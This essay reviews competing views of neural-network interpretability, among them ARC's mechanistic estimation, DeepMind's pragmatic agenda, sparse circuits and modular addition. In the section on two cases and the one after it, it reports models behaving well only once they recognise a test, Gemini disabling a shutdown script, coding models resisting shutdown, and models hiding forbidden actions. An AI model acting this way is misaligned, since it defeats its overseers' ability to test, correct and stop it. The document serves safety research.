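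Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison doesn't help much, because a person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model and understand nothing. So they add that the explanation should be fairly short, and suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. This requirement is loose. If the length grew with the square root of the parameter count, the explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would be about a million characters, the length of a long novel. If it grew with the 0.8th power, which also meets the requirement, the explanation would fill about four thousand such novels, more than anyone could hold in mind.

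### Algorithms that nobody knows yet

People can only recognise an algorithm they already know. Several teams had studied networks like the ones in Yip and colleagues' paper before anyone noticed that the networks were doing numerical integration, which students learn in their first calculus course. Rarer algorithms will be harder to spot, but that is a practical problem, and involving more kinds of experts should help.

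A network might also use an algorithm that no textbook describes, and expertise in the known ones won't identify it. Gauderis and colleagues raise a related problem for causal abstraction, which can test a candidate algorithm but needs someone to have proposed one already. They suggest compressing the network first and looking for candidates in the result. Even if this works, a newly discovered algorithm lacks the main advantage that known algorithms have over newly coined words, which is a set of theorems about them, until someone proves some.

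In a parable by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, explorers find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. They can watch its memory change, but it organises its data in a way no human has thought of. To show how hard their task is, Benson-Tilsen imagines a person who has never heard of hash tables trying to discover them from the memory of an ordinary computer. A hash table stores each item at an address computed by scrambling the item's name, which makes the item quick to find again. The pattern in memory depends on the data, on which stretch of memory the program gets, and often on a random number. An expert might recognise it, but a beginner who kept only the ideas that quickly improved their predictions of the memory would discard most of the ideas that lead to hash tables. They would do better to program computers to do something useful, since people who do that tend to invent hash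 tables.

The parable also suggests that someone can predict a system without understanding it. The beginner could train a program to predict the memory perfectly and still not know what a hash table is. Someone who did know could build one from scratch, adapt the idea to another problem, or explain it to a friend.

Dmitry Vaintrob agrees with about half of this. In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, he replies that people have already decoded something just as alien, physics, mostly by ordinary science. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists used a patchwork of rules about which orbits an electron could occupy. The rules fitted many measurements, though everyone admitted they didn't make sense. Heisenberg then rearranged one of the theory's tables of numbers as a matrix, which led to a single explanation for many of the separate findings. On this account, people can start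 from sloppy ideas and reach the right concepts by refining them against data, and it doesn't matter much where they start.

One reader objected that physics is unusually easy, because data is almost unlimited and theories are simple to check. Someone in the same discussion replied that neural networks have both advantages to an even greater degree, though they are messier and less suited to elegant mathematics. Another reader raised an objection that is harder to answer, which is that physicists can often understand a system by understanding its parts, whereas biologists know a good deal about single neurons and much less about groups of them. Artificial networks look more like the biological case, since we know exactly what arithmetic each neuron does but still don't understand the network as a whole.

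Physicists also had the same atoms to study for those twenty-five years, but developers replace language models every few months. Discovery this slow will be useful mainly for algorithms that reappear in the next model.

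## The view that no person needs to understand the explanation

Recognising algorithms one at a time is slow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works on the mathematics of AI safety, proposes to remove people from the process. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation is a text in a formal language, which may be as long and unreadable as the network itself. Nobody has to read it, because a computer program takes it as input and works out how the network behaves.

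ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) turns this view into a definition. Explaining a model means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the score that training lowers as the model's answers improve. An estimate is mechanistic if it is deduced from the model's weights, rather than induced by testing the model on examples and averaging the results.

Suppose both bids in the bid network are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and someone wants to know the average output. They could run the network on random pairs of bids, and about 560 pairs would bring the typical error down to 0.01. They could also calculate the average from the weights, without running the network. The first neuron averages 1/6 and the second 1/2, so the output averages exactly 2/3.

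ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of its researchers, gives the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour looks like the behaviour one has seen. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's output averages 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator has to give 100/2ⁿ, which is nearly 0 when n is large, because nothing in the analysis connects those hundred inputs to the rest. ARC accepts this odd result. If the network really does output 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator can't give 1 until it has that explanation.

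### Compact proofs

ARC supported an attempt to apply proofs, the strictest kind of deduction, to neural networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest of k numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy in several different ways.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the result as a trade-off between the length of a proof and the accuracy it guarantees. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is very short but useless. Between these extremes, proofs that exploited more of the network's structure could guarantee the same accuracy in fewer steps. Yip and colleagues' guarantee for an MLP layer is based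 on the same idea.

However, the bounds got looser as the proofs got shorter. A short proof has to approximate, and it must assume the worst case for each resulting error. If a hundred errors can each shift a result by 0.01 in either direction, the proof has to allow for a total shift of 1, although independent errors of that size would typically add up to about 0.1. ARC gives an example from image recognition, in which one neuron detects curves and passes the result to another. A proof about the second neuron would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal, whereas interpretability researchers assume there isn't one unless someone finds it.

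ARC concluded that proofs won't work for large networks, so it based its estimators on the researchers' habit of assuming that no structure exists beyond what someone has pointed out. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that answer. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the approach to the network from the compact proofs work. The analysis roughly follows one of the proofs but estimates the error terms that the proof bounds, and its result was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were. However, the estimate guarantees nothing, and a newly discovered piece of structure could overturn it.

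### Two ways to score an estimate

ARC scores estimates in two ways, the simpler of which compares squared error with computing time. Random sampling is a convenient benchmark because its expected squared error is known to equal the variance of a single run divided by the number of runs. An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so ARC averages over many networks, for instance by adding noise to the weights.

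The other method, surprise accounting, measures how much of a fact remains a coincidence after the explanation. It counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The total is the surprise of the things stated in the explanation plus the surprise that remains once they are known.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It consists of two similar-looking halves joined by a final gate, and it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, that is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads. It takes one bit to specify that the final gate is an OR, and this makes the result much less surprising, since an OR gate outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern, and every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. One half therefore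 always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE.

| What the explanation points out | Bits it uses | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND faces an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

A trained network is surprising because training selected it from a vast number of possible networks. Picking one candidate out of 2ᵏ takes k bits of optimisation. ARC says someone fully understands a network when they have an estimate whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. Training then accounts for any coincidence that remains.

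Messy networks can have explanations that meet this standard. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list is good enough as long as no explanation has a lower total surprise. Even the three-hundred-neuron bid network could have a full explanation, which seems unattainable on the two previous views. Printing its weights still wouldn't be enough, because the explanation has to yield an estimate of how well the network performs.

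### The matching sampling principle

ARC has increasingly concentrated on squared error, which it considers the easier target. Its main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, holds that deduction can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network architecture M there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ an explanation π, at most about as long as the weights. For any tolerance ε, the estimator then has to meet three requirements:

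1. It takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is no larger than one would expect from 1/ε² random samples.
3. It is mechanistic.

As it stands, this has a loophole. If the only question is the network's average output, π can simply contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks for the average over x when c is chosen at random. The second requirement becomes

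E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

where E stands for an average and Var for a variance. In the bid network, c might be b's bid and x might be a's. Writing down 2/3 no longer works, because the average output now depends on b. It is (1 + b²)/2, and an estimator needs to know something about the network to get that right for every b.

ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that large discrepancies have reasons. Suppose a rough analysis predicts that a circuit will output 1 half the time, but it outputs 1 only 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. If the gap is too large to be an accident, something in the circuit must cause it, and π can point to the cause. Perhaps several gates share inputs. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, π lists the ten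 bits and the estimator checks the combinations.

Knowing that an explanation exists is little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle in which another program builds π while the network trains, in roughly the time the training takes. *A Mike's-Eye View* adds a reason for watching the training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were like that, studying them after training would be hopeless.

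Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call the conjecture bold. It implies that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. Their own result concerns untrained networks with random weights. They describe each layer's activations by their averages, how they vary together, and a limited number of statistics for how far they depart from a bell curve. From these and the weights, they calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and so on to the output. In theory, the method reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the number of neurons per layer. In tests with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse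 than sampling.

ARC then set up a contest to find better methods. In the warm-up round, which used networks with eight hidden layers, the best entries built on Wu and colleagues' algorithm. The next round used 32 layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods there tended to be variations on sampling. So sampling still did better than deduction on deep networks of ordinary width, even though the networks were untrained. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the following round to give deduction a better chance.

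Training makes a network harder to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, but particular complicated departures can matter much more in a trained network. The explanation π would have to specify these, and ARC doesn't yet know what form it should take. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

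### AlgZoo

AlgZoo is a collection of trained networks small enough for people to attempt by hand, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and update their neurons after each one:

new activations = ReLU(W · old activations + v · next number)

The numbers in the list come from a bell curve centred on zero. A final set of weights turns the activations into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

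The smallest network that ARC analyses in this family has ten parameters and two neurons. It reads lists of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is never wrong. Its neurons end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so whichever is positive shows which number is larger. The first neuron of the bid network does the same thing.

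The trained network is slightly off. Its answer depends on whether

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

is positive, where a₀ and a₁ are positive coefficients. If one plots x₀ against x₁, the plane divides into six wedges, and the coefficients change only from one wedge to the next. In four of the wedges, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer ought to switch. There the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the network switches along a line that is very slightly tilted. It goes wrong only when the inputs fall in the slivers between the two lines. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the chance of this is the angle of the slivers divided by that of a full circle. This comes to 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured error rate.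 Getting the same precision by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The explanation used about 40 bits of surprise. ARC counts 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four wedges, and 22 for the close agreement between coefficients in the other two. ARC considers the network fully understood because it finds it plausible that training applied about as much optimisation, since training probably had to push those coefficients together. This is a judgement, as nobody measured the optimisation. The only firm limit on it is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits if each parameter takes the usual 32.

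Checking wedges one by one is impractical for long lists, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates roughly match those from sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network, and the analysis led to a hand-built network that is right 99.99% of the time.

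The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons. It looks for the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could interpret several of its neurons. One approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, or zero if it doesn't. On the next step the network adds the two to get the new maximum, as the bid network does. Three more neurons each hold a maximum minus the latest number. One of these maximums covers the whole list so far, and the other two each leave out one recent number. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second largest number. A person would probably do the task by remembering the two largest numbers and their positions.

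ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 to any of them. Eleven of the 16 mostly have dense connections that are hard to read this way. The approximate readings also get less accurate as the neurons get more complicated. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to find an estimate that matched sampling on average over networks like this one.

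Two readers of the announcement attempted the challenge. One found that the activity of four neurons depends closely on the two largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest appeared. The other, Martin Keane, found that the network's state traces a spiral as it processes the list, and that the angle along the spiral encodes a position in it. When asked to use this to estimate the accuracy, Keane worked out that the pattern of active neurons is quite stable after a large input, so the steps of the calculation reduce to one linear map for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy.

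That is real progress by the standards of the previous section, but it leaves out the network's errors, which matter most for estimating its accuracy. Keane simplified the analysis by setting every number except the largest two to zero, and the network is always right on such lists. Its errors therefore depend on the other eight numbers.

### Explaining and certifying

ARC argues that making a mechanistic estimate requires finding the reason for a network's behaviour, while sampling shows only that there is some reason. Such an estimate could therefore reasonably count as an explanation even if nobody can follow it. It arguably also meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, none of which requires a human reader.

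AlgZoo suggests that estimating a network's behavior is different from understanding it. People who studied the 432-parameter network learned enough to build a better one, but they can't estimate the original's accuracy from its weights. Wu and colleagues can calculate the average output of random networks very precisely without learning how to build or repair anything. ARC could fairly reply that a random network has no design to learn about. The best test would be a trained network with an accurate but unreadable explanation, and so far there isn't one. People analyzed the two small networks that ARC claims to understand, and they could follow the analysis.

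Such an estimate also doesn't certify a network. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check that π is true. The accuracy guarantee would apply to the method on average over training runs, so a particular π could still be wrong. Someone who doubts an algorithm-level explanation can test its steps with interventions. The obvious way to check an estimate based on a text they can't read is to compare it with samples, but ARC most wants estimates for behaviour too rare to appear in samples.

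People also still have to understand the question. An estimator needs a mathematical description of both the loss and the inputs, which is easy to give for lists of random numbers and hard for a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that no deduction from the weights could reveal how often people ask for homework help. It proposes learning such facts from data and using deduction only for the model, because training may have shaped the model to look good, while nobody has shaped people's questions to deceive. Deciding what the loss should be belongs to Marr's top level, and a formal estimate can't make that decision.

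The published summary of a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle might supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. ARC claims less in the AlgZoo post, calling its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". That description fits better, because an estimator could satisfy the principle without making a network any clearer to a person. ARC also says it is less interested in understanding for its own sake than in applications such as estimating the probability of rare events, where even partial success might be useful.

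## The view that an explanation is judged by its use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, small networks that each rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The team scored each version on how accurately it rebuilt the activations and how few features it needed, and the scores improved. But Nanda, who leads the team, doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year, because nobody knew what a better score would make possible.

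The team learned more once it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. Researchers had predicted that a probe built on an autoencoder's features would hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were good at finding features nobody was looking for, such as those that indicate whether a model has stored any facts about a person or place. When the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools worked better.

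In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, such as models that behave differently when someone is testing them. Since nobody can study future models yet, researchers pick a proxy task, which is a measurable version of the problem in a current model. They first try the methods that take the least effort, including rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning and training a probe, and develop a new method only if those fail. Curiosity-driven work is welcome, but after about two weeks the researcher should look for a task that shows the insight is real.

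### Two cases

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, because Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user, which is called a steering vector. When they subtracted this vector from Sonnet's activations during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They didn't know how Sonnet recognised a test, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this vector.

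Nanda and colleagues point out a gap in the example. The vector might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour. They don't think this happened, but a researcher who understood how Sonnet detects tests, and what it does with the result, would know whether it had.

In the second case, the team looked into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The model was working through a list of maths problems at the time. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. They added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and Gemini always complied. They stopped there, without having looked at a single activation. (Another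 group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resist even with that line.)

On this view, what an explanation is for determines whether it should use task concepts or name an algorithm. The steering vector needed only a rough direction for the concept "this is a test", while Yip and colleagues' error guarantee for modular addition needed the algorithm. The shutdown case needed neither. The team would also judge reverse-engineering by what it achieves on tasks, and would welcome a complicated method that did well on them.

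Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that works only when a model openly thinks "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test set full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives more carefully. They sensibly recommend checking regularly for ways a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. This is easier for someone who knows what the detector responds to.

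### The compression argument

The team's reasons for giving up on full reverse-engineering are mostly practical. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. Networks can also compensate for an ablated part, which muddies the result. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and argue that the goal may be impossible in principle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

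1. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes.
2. An explanation that a person can work with has to be short, ideally under a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.
3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.
4. A looser summary is possible, but it loses the edge cases, which is where many of the risks are.

Compressing a terabyte into a kilobyte, a reduction by a factor of a billion, may be possible because a file's size is a poor guide to the length of its shortest description. A table listing the sum of every pair of numbers below a million would have a trillion entries and fill about seven terabytes, but the rule for adding in columns reproduces all of them and fits in a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves mention that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which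 suggests that the weights take up more room than their content requires.

The third step is also weaker than it looks, because a short description can be useless as a design. The rules of chess, together with an instruction to examine every possible continuation, specify perfect play in about a page, but no computer could finish the search. A network that has to choose a good move in a fraction of a second may need to be large, even if what it approximates can be described briefly. But that page describes chess at Marr's top level and doesn't explain how a particular network picks its moves. If the network's own procedure fitted on a page, engineers could probably build a smaller network, so the step mostly holds for algorithm-level explanations.

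Some of what a language model contains surely has no short description. Suppose it has memorised the birthdays of a million people, spread evenly over the year. Each takes about 8.5 bits to record, so the whole list takes about a megabyte, and no clever theory will shorten it. This needn't worry anyone much. A person can understand that the model looks up names in a list, and consult the list when a particular birthday matters. (ARC's criterion for full understanding allows for memorised lists as well.)

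Exceptions that interfere with the rest of the computation are a bigger problem. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks combine some legible structure with a long tail of messy heuristics, and that interpretability has made progress almost entirely on the legible part. Researchers can't set these heuristics aside as separate facts, like birthdays, because any one of them might override the main procedure on some input. A reader of Gao's reply, discussed below, observed that this undermines even the modest goal of answering one question at a time. To be certain of an answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which requires knowing about everything else in the model.

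The compression argument is a good one against the hope that someone could hold a complete explanation of a large model in their head. It still allows short and fairly accurate explanations of particular behaviours, and researchers have to investigate to find out how many behaviours have them. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the results so far are discouraging. In 2023, for example, a DeepMind team spent months tracing one task through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists start with weather systems rather than molecules. This approach leads to tools much like steering vectors.

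### The case for ambition

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to the DeepMind team within days. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons for still trying to understand networks fully.

First, understanding a model can let us distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. Gao compares this to debugging a program. A programmer can add print statements and learn a little from each run, or can open a debugger and find at once that several assumptions were wrong. A model that behaves well because it has good aims may give the same answers on every available test as one that expects to be caught if it misbehaves, in which case there is no task score to improve.

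Gao's second reason is that a method whose workings people understand is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails. The past year has provided some support for this, because reading a model's written reasoning, one of the pragmatists' best simple methods, is becoming less effective. The shutdown case was easy because Gemini wrote its reasoning down, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

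Lindsey nevertheless draws a conclusion closer to the DeepMind team's. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models completely, but now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to investigate why.

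### Circuits in sparse models

Gao's main evidence of progress in ambitious work is a project on weight sparsity. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, nearly every neuron connects to everything it can. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

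They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when they froze everything outside it at its average activation. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

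One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, or channels through which a layer reads or writes) and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the current position.
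3. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, with a high average indicating a nested list. This method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives in 10. When the researchers tested the complete model on long nested lists, it made the predicted mistake. Dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had analyzed, made the same mistake.

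Gao hopes for this kind of result, in which an explanation of one model correctly predicts a failure in others. But the researchers chose to interpret circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones, so no one will build a leading model this way. Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models to mirror existing dense ones, with preliminary success. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott say.

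A small circuit can also be a wrong account of how the model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually yield smaller circuits, then searched for circuits in the same way on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, though the model had no reason to have learned this task. In another test, a sentence mentioned two people and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. Drori searched using only sentences with one male and one female name, and many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. The full model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time when both people had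 the same gender.

Drori blames the search rather than sparse training, and notes that freezing activations at their average, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits than setting them to zero. This criticism doesn't affect the bracket result, because the complete model made the mistake.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask how much of a model has a short description when nobody selects the easy parts. They sampled individual nonzero weights from MLP layers, ablated each one, and had a language model describe the contexts in which the ablation mattered. A description passed if it reliably accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on new text while applying to no more than half of all positions. Descriptions passed for 15% and 9.6% of the weights in two sparse models,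 and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. In the dense models, 12–13% of the descriptions had passed on the text used to write them, but most of those failed on new text.

These figures only weakly support the sceptics about dense models. A single weight may be the wrong unit to examine, just as a single decimal digit is the wrong unit for recognising powers of two. Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that whole neurons in ordinary language models give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so even the 15% falls short of describing an algorithm.

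### A task that could settle it

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The DeepMind team accepts a successful prediction as a proxy task, and the bracket experiment included one. But nobody tested whether someone who had never seen the circuit could have found the same failure by trying a few long lists.

A fair test would give one group a full account of a circuit and another group probes, steering vectors and the model's outputs. Both groups would have the same amount of time, and the test would compare how well they predict the model's behaviour on new kinds of input. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to mirror a dense one only on a narrow and important range of behaviour, such as deception, which would make a suitable subject for the test. Nobody has yet shown that understanding such a circuit is more useful than a simple probe.

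The contest is hard to set up fairly. Scoring it requires examples where the organisers know whether the model is deceiving, and anyone with enough of those can train a probe on them. Gao expects understanding to matter most where there are no such examples. The organisers could instead plant the behaviour and keep it secret from the contestants. Anthropic has run such a game, in which researchers had to discover a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. But the contestants also had the training data, and Nanda and colleagues point out that some of the winning methods amounted to a clever search for suspicious documents.

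## Modular addition: a network explained by Fourier components

The standard example of a network that people have explained without task concepts is a small transformer that does modular addition. This is how people add hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because the count starts again at twelve. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Given 55 and 71, the transformer should answer 13, because the sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13. The network uses cosines to do this, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

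### Adding with cosines

Suppose the numbers on a clock with p hours sit at equal distances around a circle. Adding b then means turning by b steps, and the count starts again by itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, each step is k times as long, so the number a sits at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p. The procedure has four steps:

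1. Look up where the inputs sit on each circle. The embedding of a supplies cos ωa and sin ωa, and the embedding of b supplies cos ωb and sin ωb.
2. Combine them into the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb
   sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa · cos ωb + cos ωa · sin ωb
3. Score every possible answer c by how close it sits to the sum:
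   cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) · cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) · sin ωc
4. Add up each answer's scores over all the circles, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For a given c, cos ωc and sin ωc are fixed numbers, so the network's last layer can store them as weights and compute the score as a weighted sum.

This is easy to check by hand on a clock with seven hours, where 3 + 5 = 8, which is 1. At k = 1, the number 3 sits at 154.3°, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43. The number 5 sits at 257.1°, with a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97. The identities in step 2 give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which is the position of the number 1, at 51.4°. The scores are:

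| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Every frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but each also gives two wrong answers a fairly close score of 0.62. These wrong answers are different for each frequency, so their high scores cancel when the scores from all the frequencies are added.

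On a clock with 113 hours, the best wrong answers score much closer to the right one. With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.9985, a gap of about 0.0015. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers come close. At k = 14, they are the ones 8 away from the right answer, because 8 × 14 = 112, one step short of a full turn. At k = 35, those answers score −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the scores from all five are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are 16 away, score 2.6. This gap is more than 1,500 times as wide as the gap with one frequency.

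A network with one frequency could also widen the gap by multiplying its scores by several thousand. But that would take large weights, and the researchers trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

### The evidence

The network has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It reads a, b and an equals sign, and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually gave the right answer for all 12,769.

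The researchers found the cosines by rewriting the embedding in a Fourier basis. Each of the embedding's 128 coordinates assigns a value to every number from 0 to 112, so it can be written as a sum of waves. There are 56 possible frequencies, and a table of random numbers would contain some of each. Only six were appreciable in the embedding, and the later layers used five.

The same five frequencies appear at every later stage. The weights from the MLP neurons to the answers use ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the remainder of those weights is less than 0.55% of their size. Along these directions, cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b) account for 93–98% of the variance in the activations. A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million output scores.

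Step 2 needs products such as cos ωa · cos ωb, and some of them come from attention. In two of the four heads, the attention weight on a is a wave, and it multiplies the wave the head carries over from the embedding. The other two heads mostly amplify the embedding. The MLP neurons also behave as if they contained products. For 433 of the 512, a formula made of sines and cosines of one frequency and their products explains more than 85% of the variance.

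A good fit could still be a coincidence, as with the probe that found an unused threshold in the bid network, so Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, each used three or four frequencies. The frequencies differed, but removing them had similar effects.

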